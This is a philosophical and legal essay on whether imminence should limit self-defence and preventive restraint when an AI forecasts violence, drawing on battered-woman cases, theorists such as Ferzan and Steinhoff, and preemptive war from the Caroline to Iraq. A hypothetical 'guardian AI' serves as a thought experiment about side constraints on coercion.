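# Imminence and the preventive restraint of people whom an AI predicts will attack

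## What do imminence, preemption and prevention mean?

Self-defence is the main exception to the rule that one person may not harm another. It usually permits force against an attacker only when the attack is under way or about to happen, a condition lawyers call imminence. Forecasts of violence make this condition harder to apply. If software can pick out a likely attacker days ahead, somebody could take his weapon or lock him up long before the attack is imminent. Preventive restraint limits a person's liberty or means in this way to stop a forecast attack. The person restrained is a predicted aggressor, someone a forecaster expects to attack but who has not begun to do so.

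### An attack in five stages

Suppose that an AI has access to a man's messages, purchases and location. On a Monday it forecasts that he will attack his former partner at her home on Saturday evening. As it happens the forecast is right, though nobody can know that on Monday. His week goes like this:

1. Anger. On Monday he learns that she is seeing someone else, and he writes to a friend that he could kill her.
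2. A settled intention. By Wednesday he has decided to do it, and has chosen the day.
3. Buying a weapon. On Thursday he buys a handgun, legally.
4. Driving to her house. On Saturday evening he puts the gun in his car and sets out. The drive takes forty minutes.
5. Raising the weapon. She opens the door and he lifts the gun.

Professional threat assessors work with a similar sequence. The Texas School Safety Center's *School Behavioral Threat Assessment Toolkit* describes a "pathway to violence" typical of school shooters and others who attack a chosen target, in which they have the idea, make a plan, acquire the means and then carry out the act. The five stages above combine the plan with the settled intention and split the act into the drive and the raised gun, because the attack is much closer when the gun is raised.

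The Texas School Safety Center adds that many people have passing thoughts of violence when they feel wronged, and that most do not act on them. So on Monday the man looks much like many men who will never hurt anyone. He can also stop at any later stage, by returning the gun or turning the car round. For much of the week he may have broken no law, and the FBI, in its work on how active shooters behave before they attack, observed that the authorities may struggle to decide how to intervene when nobody has yet committed a crime.

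### Force before the attack

Imminence is the requirement that an attack be about to happen before anyone may use defensive force. The attack is clearly imminent at stage five but not at the first three stages, when the man is at least two days from reaching the woman's door. The drive is harder to classify because forty minutes is short, but still gives him time to change his mind and her time to leave the house.

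Statutes word the imminence requirement differently. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (Allhoff, 2019) quotes the Illinois statute, which requires a person to reasonably believe that force is necessary against another's "imminent use of unlawful force". The Model Penal Code, a model statute on which a number of American states have drawn, is a little looser. It requires the defender to believe that force is "immediately necessary" against unlawful force "on the present occasion". The drafters chose those words to cover a defender who disables an assailant who is leaving to fetch reinforcements, even though that assailant is not about to strike. Suppose the man came to the door unarmed, told the woman he was going to shoot her, and walked back to his car for the gun. The Code could cover force against him while his back was turned, and a strict reading of "imminent" might not, but neither wording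 would cover force used against him on Monday.

Force is preemptive when a defender strikes first against an attack that he believes is about to happen, as when a neighbour tackles the man in the doorway who is reaching for the gun. It is preventive when the defender strikes against an attack that may come later, as when an officer locks the man up on Wednesday. The two words are most familiar from the study of war, where lawyers still measure imminence by a nineteenth-century formula named after the steamboat Caroline. Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, separates the two kinds of war by how certain the coming violation of rights is, rather than by how soon it will come.

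Alexander (2011) points out in *Self-Defense* that all self-defence is preemptive, because it comes before the act to which it responds. The woman who shoots first at stage five is responding to a bullet that the man has not fired, so she too is acting on a prediction, although a very good one about the next second or so.

The last effective moment is the latest time at which a defender can still stop an attack. Military writers use much the same idea. *Just Strike* (Huntsman, 2018), a guide to preemptive self-defence for commanders, ties preemption to the last window of opportunity. The last effective moment depends on who is defending and with what. For a strong neighbour standing in the hallway, it comes at stage five, just before the shot. If the nearest police officers need thirty minutes to reach the house, they must leave by the time the man is ten minutes into his drive. For a defender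 who can only block the sale of the gun, it comes on Thursday. So a single attack can have several last effective moments, and some may pass well before the attack is imminent.

### The conditions of justified defence

Calling defensive force justified means that it was not wrong. Allhoff explains that a person with an excuse, by contrast, did something wrong but is not to blame for it. Justification ordinarily requires an unjust threat, necessity, proportionality and imminence.

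A threat is unjust when the person threatened has done nothing that would make the harm fair. The man's gun is an unjust threat to the woman. An officer who aims at the man to save her also threatens him, but not unjustly.

Necessity is the requirement that no less harmful measure would avert the attack. On the standard understanding in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), a defender ranks the available means and uses only the highest-ranked one. What is available depends on the defender's skills and evidence. An expert could perhaps knock an attacker out harmlessly, but that option is not available to a woman who has never learned how, and neither is an escape route of which she has no evidence.

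The ranking depends on how likely each measure is to work as well as how much harm it does. Suppose she could kill the man, with a 0.9 chance of saving her own life, or break his arm, with a 0.1 chance. Most people would accept that killing him is necessary, even though breaking his arm might have worked. If breaking his arm had a 0.7 chance, killing him might not be necessary.

Proportionality requires that the harm done in defence not be excessive compared with the harm averted. The encyclopedia's example is a woman who can stop a slap only by killing the attacker with a flamethrower. The killing is necessary to stop the slap, but it is obviously wrong. In the doorway on Saturday, the woman's life is at stake, so killing the man would be proportionate.

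The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has long sections on liability, proportionality and necessity but none on imminence, which is much more prominent in the law.

Imminence is also easy to confuse with necessity. Allhoff recounts a Florida case that shows the difference. A taxi driver named Smiley had taken a drunken man home from a bar. They argued, the man came at him with a knife, and Smiley shot him dead. The attack was imminent, but the shooting was unnecessary because Smiley was still in his seat and could have driven away. Florida then required people to retreat if they could, and Smiley was convicted of murder at trial. The legislature removed the duty soon afterwards. The man with the handgun may present the reverse case, in which force is necessary before the attack is imminent. Writers disagree over whether imminence adds anything to necessity in such a case.

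### Liability to defensive harm

Liability explains why the attacker may not complain when these conditions are met. A person is liable to defensive harm when, because of what he has done, necessary and proportionate defensive force does not wrong him. The man in the doorway is liable. If an officer breaks his arm to save the woman, the man has forfeited his right against that harm, so he has no claim to compensation and may not fight back.

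Liability differs from criminal guilt, and it is not a punishment. It also has a limit, so a person may be liable to have an arm broken but not to be killed.

Philosophers give several accounts of what makes a person liable. On the culpability account, he must be blameworthy for the threat he poses. On the responsibility account, he need only be morally responsible for it, as someone can be who takes a known risk and has bad luck. On Judith Jarvis Thomson's still broader account, a person is liable if he will violate the victim's right not to be harmed unless she harms him, even if he is as innocent as someone blown down a well on top of her by the wind. At stage five, the man meets the conditions of all three accounts. Earlier in the week, it is less clear whether he already poses a threat or is only going to pose one.

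Harming a person who is not liable needs a different defence. It may be the lesser evil, as when a bystander diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. The one person keeps his right not to be harmed, so the good achieved must be much greater than the harm, and many people think that somebody owes him compensation. Anyone who wants to detain the man on Monday could in principle claim that he is already liable, or concede that he is not and claim that detention is the lesser evil.

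The choice also affects necessity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a victim who can escape death either by pushing his attacker off a ledge, which will break the attacker's leg, or by jumping off himself, which will break his own arm. Most people think he may push, although a broken leg is worse than a broken arm. An influential explanation is that harm to a liable person counts for less. Suppose the woman would be safe if she spent the week at her sister's or if the man spent it in a cell. His week in the cell counts for less if he is liable, but if he is not, it counts in full and her week away is much the smaller harm.

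A third party may also defend the victim. The Illinois statute covers force in defence of "another", and the usual view is that anyone well placed may act against a liable attacker, since his liability does not depend on who the defender is. Some philosophers add that the victim must consent, or at least not refuse. This condition would matter if the woman, told of the forecast, asked everyone to leave the man alone.

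### The guardian AI

So far the AI has only made a forecast. A guardian AI is a hypothetical AI that also uses force, but only to stop aggression. It does not coerce anyone for any other reason, so it would not make the man apologise, stop him from drinking, or compel him to see a counsellor for his own good.

The guardian AI's closest relative in political philosophy is the minimal state that Robert Nozick defended in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, such a state protects life, liberty, property and contract, but does not redistribute wealth, make people moral or protect them from themselves. Even a minimal state needs something close to a monopoly on force, whereas the guardian AI does not, and the police could work alongside it.

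Designers can build an aversion to coercion into such a system in two ways. They can have it aim to minimise the total amount of coercion in the world, whoever does the coercing. Or they can give it a side constraint, which is a limit on what an agent may do that holds even when breaking it would prevent more violations by others. Nozick thought rights were side constraints. In the encyclopedia's example, one person can stop a murderer from killing three people only by killing an innocent fourth. A side constraint forbids killing the fourth, even though three murders are worse than one.

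The same structure applies to milder coercion. Suppose three kidnappers will each hold a victim for a day, and an AI can stop them only by locking up an innocent passer-by for a day. An AI that minimises coercion will lock up the passer-by, because one day of confinement is less than three, but an AI under a side constraint will not. In the case of the angry man, the minimising AI will weigh a week of detention against the attack and its likelihood on Monday. The constrained AI must first decide whether he has done anything that permits force against him.

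Nozick's constraint forbids *unprovoked* killing, and the guardian AI may likewise use force against aggression. When it may use force therefore depends on what counts as aggression and when aggression starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Nozick notes that the idea of aggression seems to need a prior account of people's rights, so the word alone isn't enough to decide when force is allowed. Nozick was also less strict in places than his opening pages suggest. In a chapter on risk, he allowed some crossings of a person's boundaries without consent, provided that the person receives full compensation.

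### From watching to injury

Defensive force is only one of the things that a person or an AI could do about the forecast. Seven responses, roughly in order of severity, are:

| Response | In the example | What the man loses |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | The AI keeps following his messages and movements | Privacy |
| Warning the target | The AI tells the woman what it expects | Privacy, and her trust |
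| Talking to the person | The AI, or a friend, tries to calm him and offers help | Very little, if he can end the conversation |
| Reporting | The AI passes the forecast to the police | Privacy, and perhaps more if the police act |
| Removing a weapon | Someone blocks the sale or takes the gun | Property, and the means of attack |
| Detention | Someone holds him until the danger has passed | Liberty |
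| Injury | Someone wounds or kills him | Health or life |

The first four involve no force, though a report may lead the police to use some. Removing the weapon and detaining him are preventive restraint if they happen before he has begun to attack. The order is only approximate, because how long a measure lasts also matters. Many people would rather spend an hour in a police station than live under constant surveillance for ten years. Necessity applies to the whole list, so if warning the woman would very probably keep her safe, detaining him is not justified.

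Five stages and seven responses give thirty-five combinations, and a few of them are easy to judge. Shooting the man on Monday because he is angry would be murder. Shooting him in the doorway, when nothing less will save the woman, is a textbook case of justified defence. The central question is at which stage each response becomes permissible in the remaining cases, and whether the quality of the forecast changes that stage. Suppose the AI's forecast on Monday could give a 99 per cent chance of an attack, where another system's could give only 10 per cent. Would the better forecast permit someone to take the gun on Thursday, or detain the man on Wednesday? Alexander found that almost none of the large body of writing on self-defence dealt with how probable the anticipated act must be. More philosophers now write about defence under uncertainty, but most of the debate still concerns what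 a defender may do given the facts, including facts she cannot know.

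## Why must an attack be imminent before a person may use force?

Most American states treat imminence and necessity as separate conditions of self-defence. A person who had no other way to save her life can therefore lose her legal defence because she acted too soon. This is odd, because necessity already forbids force when the defender could escape, call the police or wait. Allhoff points out that if none of those would save her, the imminence requirement rules out her only means of protecting herself.

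The rule looks more sensible in a case like *Ha v. State*, from Alaska. A man named Buu beat Ha, then came back with a hammer and yelled that he would kill him. Ha hid on a neighbouring boat all night. In the morning he went looking for Buu, found him returning from the grocery store, and shot him in the back, firing thirteen times. The court accepted that Ha may have reasonably feared that Buu would kill him someday, but it held that "inevitable" harm is not the same as "imminent" harm, and that a fear of future harm does not entitle anyone to hunt down an enemy.

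### Norman and Lavallee

In *Defending Imminence*, Ferzan recounts a much harder case, *State v. Norman*. Judy Norman married at fourteen. For twenty years her husband, J.T., beat her, burned her with cigarettes, forced her into prostitution and made her eat pet food out of a bowl. She tried several times to leave, and each time he found her, took her home and beat her.

The violence got worse in the last two days of his life. The police came to the house, but she would not file a complaint because she thought he would kill her for it. Within an hour she tried to kill herself. The next day she went to a social services office to apply for welfare benefits, and he followed her and forced her to come home. He threatened to cut her throat. Her mother called the sheriff's department, but nobody came. That evening, while he slept, she took a crying grandchild to her mother's house, picked up a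 pistol there, went back and shot him in the back of the head.

The trial judge would not let the jury consider self-defence, and the jury convicted her of voluntary manslaughter. In 1988 the North Carolina Court of Appeals reversed the conviction because it thought the judge should have let the jury decide. The state's supreme court reversed that ruling in 1989. J.T. was asleep, so no attack was under way, and the court thought his wife had "ample time and opportunity" to stop the abuse by other means. It also called her predictions of future assaults "entirely speculative", since he had never injured her in a way that came close to killing her.

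So the court had more than one reason to reject her claim. If she had other ways to escape, her act was unnecessary, whatever the timing. The doubt about whether J.T. would ever have killed her concerns the accuracy of her prediction. A jury could have weighed both her alternatives and her prediction.

The Supreme Court of Canada took a different view a year later, in *R v. Lavallee*. Kevin Rust had often beaten Angelique Lavallee. During a party at their home he threatened to kill her once the guests had gone, and she shot him in the back of the head as he was leaving the room. A jury acquitted her after hearing a psychiatrist explain the effects of prolonged abuse. The Manitoba Court of Appeal ordered a new trial, but the Supreme Court restored the acquittal. Justice Bertha Wilson held that the law did not require Lavallee to wait until an assault was under way. Borrowing a phrase from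 a New Mexico court, she wrote that such a rule would sentence a battered woman to "murder by installment". Lavallee's case was easier than Norman's in one respect, because Rust was awake and had threatened to act that night. Canada's parliament rewrote the defence in 2012, and imminence is now one of several factors a court considers in deciding whether force was reasonable.

Wilson also accepted that a woman who has lived with a violent man may read the signs of an attack better than an outsider can. The Supreme Court of New Jersey had said much the same about a wife whose husband had beaten her as often as once a week for seven years. Some scholars reply that she is making an ordinary inference from what the same man has done before in similar circumstances, rather than using a special ability. On either view, a forecast can help make a defender's belief reasonable.

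Such killings are uncommon. Ferzan cites a survey of cases in which battered women killed. Three quarters of the women acted during a confrontation, and only 8 per cent of the men were asleep.

### "Immediately necessary"

The Model Penal Code requires that force be "immediately necessary", so a court asks whether the defender has to act now, rather than whether the attacker is about to strike. This wording has done little to help people like Judy Norman, though in theory it should. Ferzan reports that states using it have typically been stricter about timing than other states. One court reasoned that "imminent" covers a longer period than "immediate".

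In Texas, one of the states that followed the Code, Nelda Lane had left her husband when he telephoned, described how he would cut her open, and said he would track her down and kill their daughter too. He had told two friends that he meant to kill Lane. She paced all night, drove eight miles to the house and shot him as he slept. The court upheld her murder conviction because threats alone did not show that she faced immediate harm. Ferzan asks whether Lane could have acted when her husband bought a weapon, when he came to her house, when he broke in, or only when he raised the knife. These points are close to the last three stages of the angry man's week.

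In Nebraska, which also follows the Code, a prisoner named Schroeder stabbed a sleeping cellmate who had a reputation for sexual violence and had said that he might collect on a gambling debt that night. The court's majority saw "a very real danger" in legalising preventive assaults based on threats. A dissenting judge argued that nobody could expect Schroeder to stay awake all night, every night.

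### The argument for acting earlier

Paul Robinson, an American criminal law scholar, argued in 1984 that the right to use force should not depend on when the attack will come. He imagined a kidnapper who tells his prisoner that he will kill him in a week. Each morning, when the kidnapper brings food, the prisoner has a chance to kill him and escape. Robinson thought it absurd to make the prisoner wait until the kidnapper is standing over him with a knife. He argued that a defender who cannot safely wait must be free to act "as early as is required to defend himself effectively". He objected even to the Code's wording, because it might make the prisoner wait until the last morning.

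On this view, imminence is a proxy for necessity. A distant attack usually leaves time for a milder response, so force against it is usually unnecessary. When no milder response is available, force is necessary even though the attack is distant, and courts should not require imminence.

Ferzan agrees that the prisoner may kill, but for another reason. Kidnapping is already an attack, and he may use deadly force to end it whether or not anyone plans to murder him. She says the same of Judy Norman. If Norman truly could not leave, she was a hostage, so she did not have to show that her husband was about to kill her. Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and Imminence*, makes the same point about a family locked in their home by a gang that plans to kill them the next day. The philosopher Jeff McMahan had used that case to show that people may kill before an attack is imminent. He objects that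 a short captivity would not by itself justify killing anyone, so the planned murder must be part of the justification. Steinhoff concedes that the plan makes the present attack more serious, but he denies that it would justify the same force if nobody were yet holding the family captive. I think this reply succeeds, so Robinson's example is of little help in deciding whether force may be used against a man who has not yet used force on anyone.

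In *Targeted Killing and the Imminence Requirement*, Christopher gives the example of a Western in which a gunslinger calls out a peaceful sheepherder, who has to let him draw first. Christopher argues that the sheepherder has a right to defend himself but can't use it in time unless he is much faster than the gunslinger, and that real attackers choose victims who are slower than they are. Steinhoff replies that German courts apply a less strict rule. They treat an attack as imminent once someone advances in a threatening way, so the sheepherder need not wait for the gunslinger's hand to move.

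Allhoff begins his case for dropping the imminence requirement by re-examining Schroeder, Ha and Norman. He finds that the courts could have rejected each self-defense claim because force was unnecessary, without also requiring an imminent attack. Schroeder could have called the warden, Ha could have gone to the police, and Norman, he says more hesitantly, could perhaps have left.

Allhoff then looks for cases in which force is necessary and the harm is days away. Carl is repairing the outside of a space station when Denise moves to cut his tether. He has a pistol and enough air for two days, so his death is not imminent, but Allhoff thinks he may obviously shoot her. Steinhoff replies that imminence concerns the attack, not the harm. Someone who is about to fire a ray that will kill you painlessly in ten years is already attacking you, and Denise is already attacking Carl. Allhoff anticipates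 this objection and answers that some statutes, such as the one in Illinois, use the phrase "imminent death". That is a good reason to reword the Illinois statute, but it does not show that Carl may shoot Denise a week earlier because she is likely to cut the tether.

A better example is his variation on the Code's case of the assailant who goes for reinforcements. Albert is in a locked cell with one bullet, and Bertha is leaving to fetch a crowd who will kill him. He can stop her now or face all of them later. Most readers will probably agree that he may shoot her. But Bertha has already announced the attack and taken the first step towards it. The example therefore supports using force a little before an attack is imminent, but it doesn't show whether force is justified before the attacker has taken any step.

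Robinson's principle, which drops the imminence requirement, would let somebody use force against the angry man as early as Thursday if stopping the gun sale were the only way to protect his former partner. Usually she could be protected in other ways, such as by staying with her sister or having the police wait at her door on Saturday. Force on Thursday would then fail the necessity test as well as the imminence test. The defendants in the court cases killed because they were too weak to do anything milder. Judy Norman, for example, could not have held her husband in a room until help arrived. A defender with more means, such as a police force, has less reason to kill early, but it can take milder measures early.

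Alexander's position is more cautious than Allhoff's. In a 1999 article he proposed excusing anyone who commits a crime to avoid harm if a person of reasonable firmness would have done the same. Such an excuse might have kept Judy Norman out of prison, but it would not help an officer decide whether to lock the man up on Wednesday, because it concedes that the act was wrong. Alexander also thought that someone with a malicious intention loses his standing to complain of preemptive force once the probability that he will do harm passes a threshold, which Alexander did not specify. On that view, the man has standing to complain on Monday, when he has no settled intention, but from Wednesday his standing depends on the forecast.

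### Mistakes about people who have not attacked

The most familiar defence of the imminence requirement is that people are bad at predicting one another. The criminal law scholar Joshua Dressler calls human beings the "wild cards" in any predictive game because they can always choose differently. He thinks predicting an attack far ahead makes error dangerously more likely.

Steinhoff adds that a man who is drawing a gun to shoot you will rarely stop, partly because people who have resolved to act at a certain moment tend to do so almost automatically when it arrives. A man who plans to shoot you in a few weeks has many more chances to reconsider as he eats, works, pays his bills and talks to his family. The imminence rule also protects people who were never going to attack. Steinhoff is more concerned with innocent people whom frightened defenders mistake for attackers than with sparing the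 guilty.

Waiting can also reduce a person's chance of defending himself, as Ferzan illustrates with an example. Suppose that today there is a 30 per cent chance that A will try to kill B, and B would have a 70 per cent chance of stopping him. Later the chance of an attack will be 70 per cent, but B's chance of stopping it will have fallen to 30 per cent. If only effective defence mattered, B should act today. But he would then be using force against someone who would probably not have attacked him.

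Christopher argues that imminence is good evidence that force is necessary, but that better evidence should override it. He imagines a Judy Norman who decides not to shoot. One second later her husband wakes, pulls a gun from under his pillow and kills her. If his attack was imminent when she decided to wait, then her real husband, J.T., might also have been about to attack when she shot him, and she lacked only proof.

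This defence of imminence weakens as forecasts improve. If the AI's forecast on Monday is an accurate 10 per cent, nine in ten such men would attack nobody, but at 99 per cent only one in a hundred would be harmless. Yet a rule of law applies to everyone, including people whose forecasts are poor and people who lie about them afterwards. Allhoff grants that the best case for imminence is practical, because the requirement restrains defenders who are too quick to think force necessary. A legislature that abolished the requirement because one system forecasts well would also abolish it for Ha. At most, a good forecast supports an exception for those who hold it, provided somebody else can check it.

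### Private force and public protection

Another defence of imminence is that citizens give up most private violence in return for the state's protection. They regain the right to use force only when the state cannot protect them in time. The legal scholar George Fletcher argues this way, and Bakircioglu's *The Right to Self-Defence in National and International Law* (2009) likewise limits private force to cases where institutions cannot protect the victim. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that "the future process of law" is no adequate remedy for injuries done by force.

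Ferzan considers the institutional argument one more argument from necessity. If the right to use force depends on whether the police can help, then imminence is again just a sign that they can't. Benjamin Zipursky makes a related criticism. He argues that Fletcher has shown that people may defend themselves against imminent attacks, which nobody disputed, but has said little about why they may never do so earlier. Judy Norman's family called the sheriff and no one came, so someone who takes the institutional argument seriously should have some sympathy for her. Fletcher, however, tends to treat killings like hers as retaliation.

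In the angry man's case, the argument is fairly clear about what private people may do. From Monday to Thursday there is time to call the police, so the woman's brother may not break the man's legs. On Saturday evening, with the nearest officers thirty minutes away, he may have to act himself. An earlier and more reliable forecast strengthens this restriction, because it gives the police more time and the brother less excuse for not calling them.

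However, the argument limits only private force. It leaves threats that are not yet imminent to public authorities, but does not establish what they may do to a person who has committed no crime.

### Aggression as an act

Ferzan's defence of imminence begins with an English case, *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens*. Four sailors were adrift in a lifeboat with almost nothing to eat. After about twenty days, Dudley and Stephens killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was already close to death, and fed on his body. Suppose instead that Parker had lunged at Dudley with a knife and Dudley had killed him. Each killing might be necessary for Dudley's survival, but only the second is self-defence, because only then has Parker attacked anyone.

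The law treats necessity and self-defence very differently. The English court refused to accept necessity as a defence to murder, whereas every jurisdiction accepts self-defence. People who harm others out of necessity may also have to compensate them, unlike people who harm a liable attacker. In an American case, a shipowner who sensibly kept his boat tied to a dock during a storm had to pay the dock's owner for the damage.

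Ferzan argues that the law could no longer separate these cases if the only test were whether the defender needed to act. She adapts an example from Alexander. B is having an affair with the wife of his friend A, who is jealous, always carries a gun and draws faster than B. B reasonably believes that the wife will confess one day and that A will then kill him. B's best chance of surviving is to shoot A now, while A suspects nothing. Ferzan argues that B has nothing to defend himself against yet, because aggression is something a person does, and imminence marks the point at which he is doing it. She calls imminence the *actus reus* of aggression, the legal term for the conduct in a crime as distinct from the state of mind.

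Allhoff first replies that B could move away or ask for police protection, so killing A is not necessary. He accepts that if it were necessary, B would be permitted to kill A, since B would otherwise have to wait to be killed. His position is consistent but hard to believe. By the same reasoning, someone with a good enough forecast could be permitted to kill the angry man on the Sunday before his week begins, when he has not yet heard that his former partner is seeing anyone.

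McMahan would hold a person liable to force once he intends to kill. By forming a plan to kill, the person wrongfully raises his victim's risk of being killed, and McMahan thinks it fair that he, rather than the victim, should bear the harm. The man would then be liable from Wednesday. Steinhoff responds that people are often allowed to raise the risk to others. For example, a short-tempered man who has received credible death threats may carry a gun, although he knows that he might misuse it. This example does not quite answer McMahan, because the short-tempered man has no plan to hurt anybody. Ferzan objects more directly that an intention, when it first forms, is hard to tell from a wish or a passing fancy, and that the person who has it can still drop it.

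The gun purchase on Thursday is a difficult case for Ferzan's theory. Buying a gun in order to kill someone is an act, but she does not say that any act is enough. She compares imminence to the law of attempted crimes. Under the common law test, the defendant must have come dangerously close to completing the crime, and the purchase is probably too early for that. Under the Model Penal Code, he must have taken a substantial step that confirms his criminal purpose, and the purchase might be enough. Ferzan therefore gives a strong reason to require an act but a weaker one to require that the act come just before the harm. A person could accept her account of aggression and still think that aggression starts when the man sets out with the gun in his car, forty minutes from the woman's door.

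A more accurate forecast doesn't affect this argument. If a forecast on Monday gives a 99 per cent chance that the man will attack, it is excellent evidence of what he will do, but he still hasn't done it. However, Ferzan's conclusion applies only to self-defence, and she later defended restraining some dangerous people on other grounds.

### Two rules for two kinds of threat

Steinhoff agrees that people may sometimes use force against someone who is not yet attacking, but he denies that this is self-defence. German law has a separate justification for it, which he translates as "justifying defensive emergency". Self-defence, which covers attacks that are under way or imminent, permits harsh measures against the attacker. The defender must meet much stricter requirements under the emergency rule, which covers people who are dangerous but not attacking.

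The difference affects how much risk a defender must accept. Suppose she is under attack and is almost certain to survive if she shoots the attacker, but has only a 99 per cent chance if she uses a taser. Steinhoff says she may shoot, because if she had to use the taser, about one innocent person would die in every hundred such attacks so that the attackers might live. On this reading, necessity requires her to use the mildest of the equally safe methods, but not to give up any safety for the attacker's sake. This gives the attacker less protection than the standard view does.

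Steinhoff then compares two men. Carl walks up shouting, and seven steps away he draws a gun and points it. Dave means to commit a murder in two weeks, has bought a gun for the purpose, and is asleep in bed. Shooting either man would almost certainly prevent the killing. Using a taser on Carl, or locking Dave up until the authorities arrive, would have a 90 per cent chance of preventing it. Steinhoff thinks the intended victim may shoot Carl, but must accept some extra risk with Dave and use the milder method. He admits that ten percentage points may be too much to ask and that five or two might be fairer. He also thinks that Dave may fight back if he wakes to find someone aiming a gun at him, while Carl may not. Here Steinhoff goes further than the standard German commentaries.

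On Thursday evening the angry man is much like Dave. Steinhoff's approach would allow some force against him. It would almost never allow someone to shoot him, but it might allow someone to take the gun or hold him for a time, after considering what else could keep the woman safe. Because the possible responses range from watching him to injuring him, this approach works better than a rule that forbids all force until an attack is imminent.

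Steinhoff uses generalisations to defend letting imminence decide which rule applies. Attackers rarely stop once they have begun, defenders in the middle of an attack have no time for fine calculation, and milder methods usually work better earlier on. He allows that in rare cases the emergency rule would permit as much force as self-defence does. Allhoff could say that in those cases necessity alone justifies the force, and that the German rule only gives it another name. Steinhoff would answer that a rule for a class of cases can rest on what is normally true of the class despite exceptions, as a speed limit does.

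A better forecast could challenge the generalisation about attackers who rarely stop, for example by showing that Dave was exactly as likely as Carl to go through with a murder. Steinhoff replies that we never know this, because nobody can see the odds that a murder plan will be carried out. A guardian AI with accurate forecasts would come close to showing those odds, and to that extent Steinhoff's case for treating Dave more gently would be weaker.

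It would not disappear. Steinhoff adds that Dave would arguably have to know the odds too, since what we can reasonably expect a person to put up with depends on what he can know. On Wednesday, the angry man may not know that he is likelier than other angry men to carry out his plan. The forecast also doesn't take away the woman's alternatives. In the doorway she has a second or two, but on Wednesday she has three days, and the better the forecast, the more reason she has to use them to get away.

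## May a state strike first because it predicts an attack?

The argument that people should leave distant threats to the authorities carries less weight between states than between neighbours, because a threatened state has no police force to call. It can go to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto action there. It also cannot move its cities out of danger, whereas the angry man's former partner can spend the weekend at her sister's. But a first strike usually kills people who have threatened nobody, and a government that wants a war for other reasons can always claim that it saw an attack coming.

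### The Caroline and the UN Charter

In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada held an island in the Niagara River, and the British believed that an American steamboat, the Caroline, was supplying them. British forces crossed the river at night, boarded the boat, set it on fire and sent it towards the falls. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later told the British envoy that self-defence could justify such a raid only if the need for it was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still use his formula to judge whether an attack is imminent. Lubell (2014), in *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World*, notes that two centuries earlier the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had similarly required the danger to be immediate.

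Webster was writing for the injured side, and he set a very high standard. Taken literally, it would rule out almost any planned operation, because officers who choose a target and assemble boats have had a moment for deliberation. Britain accepted the standard anyway and claimed that the raid had met it.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter of 1945 bans the use of force between states, but Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have argued ever since about whether these words allow a state to strike first. Josef Kunz wrote in 1947 that an imminent attack was not enough, whereas Derek Bowett held in 1958 that the article left intact the older right to act against imminent danger. The International Court of Justice has twice declined to settle the question. In 2004 a panel advising the UN Secretary-General accepted force against an imminent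 attack if nothing else would stop it and the response was proportionate. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 states, keeps to the narrower reading that an imminent attack is not enough.

Force against an attack that is still remote has much less support. The Nuremberg tribunal considered Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway in 1940 to forestall an Allied landing. The judges applied Webster's formula and found that the invasion had, at most, prevented a landing at some future date. Britain and France had been planning to land, so the German forecast had some basis. The defence failed because no landing was imminent when Germany planned its invasion.

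### Walzer's three conditions

The philosopher Michael Walzer thought Webster's formula too strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he allowed a state to strike first if the enemy had shown an intent to injure it and was preparing actively enough to make that intent a real danger, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk. He still wanted to exclude the many wars that European states had fought merely because a rival was growing stronger.

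Walzer believed that Israel's first strike in 1967 met all three conditions. In May of that year, Egypt moved its army into the Sinai desert, told UN peacekeepers to leave and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, announced that if war came, Egypt would aim to destroy Israel. Waiting put Israel at a disadvantage because it relied on reservists, who could not stay mobilised for long, while Egypt could keep its regular troops near the border. On 5 June, Israel bombed Egypt's airfields and destroyed most of its air force on the ground.

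Walzer nevertheless thought Nasser probably did not mean to attack, since he could gain a good deal just by leaving his army where it was. Walzer's defence of the strike therefore rests on what Egypt had already done and on the danger Israel would have had to live with, rather than on a prediction that Egypt would have attacked. An accurate forecast in late May that put the chance of an Egyptian attack at 20 per cent would not have refuted him. Other governments seem to have judged the strike by a test closer to Webster's. Lubell cites the view that most of them found it acceptable because they thought an attack was imminent, although scholars still disagree about the facts.

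The strike on the Osirak reactor is harder to defend. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-built reactor near Baghdad, which Israel believed would produce material for nuclear bombs. Iraq was plainly hostile, since it had fought Israel in 1948 and never signed an armistice. Waiting was also risky, because the reactor was due to start operating within months, and Israel said that bombing it after that would scatter radioactive material over Baghdad. But Iraq had no bomb and was not preparing to attack with one, so the strike does not meet Walzer's condition of active preparation unless building a reactor counts as preparation.

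The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's strike. Britain saw no "instant or overwhelming necessity" for it. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* recalls the United States' position that a state's capacity to injure or even destroy another is not a sufficient reason for defensive force. If Israel was right about the fallout, however, its last effective moment came years before Iraq could have used a bomb. A rule that lets a state act at its last effective moment, however early, does not require the active preparation that Walzer does.

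### How "imminent" came to cover distant threats

The United States took a different position after the attacks of September 2001. Its 2002 National Security Strategy proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat to the capabilities and objectives of today's adversaries". Terrorists do not mass troops at a border, and one nuclear or biological weapon could kill so many people that waiting for visible preparations might be fatal. The strategy therefore called for action "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". It called such action preemptive, but O'Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, classes it as preventive.

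In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, which they accused of hiding weapons of mass destruction. Their formal legal case rested on earlier Security Council resolutions, but much of the public argument was preventive. Ferzan compared that argument with the case for acquitting abused women who kill their abusers before an attack. Inspectors who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles. Well-funded intelligence agencies had been wrong about the weapons despite watching Iraq for more than a decade.

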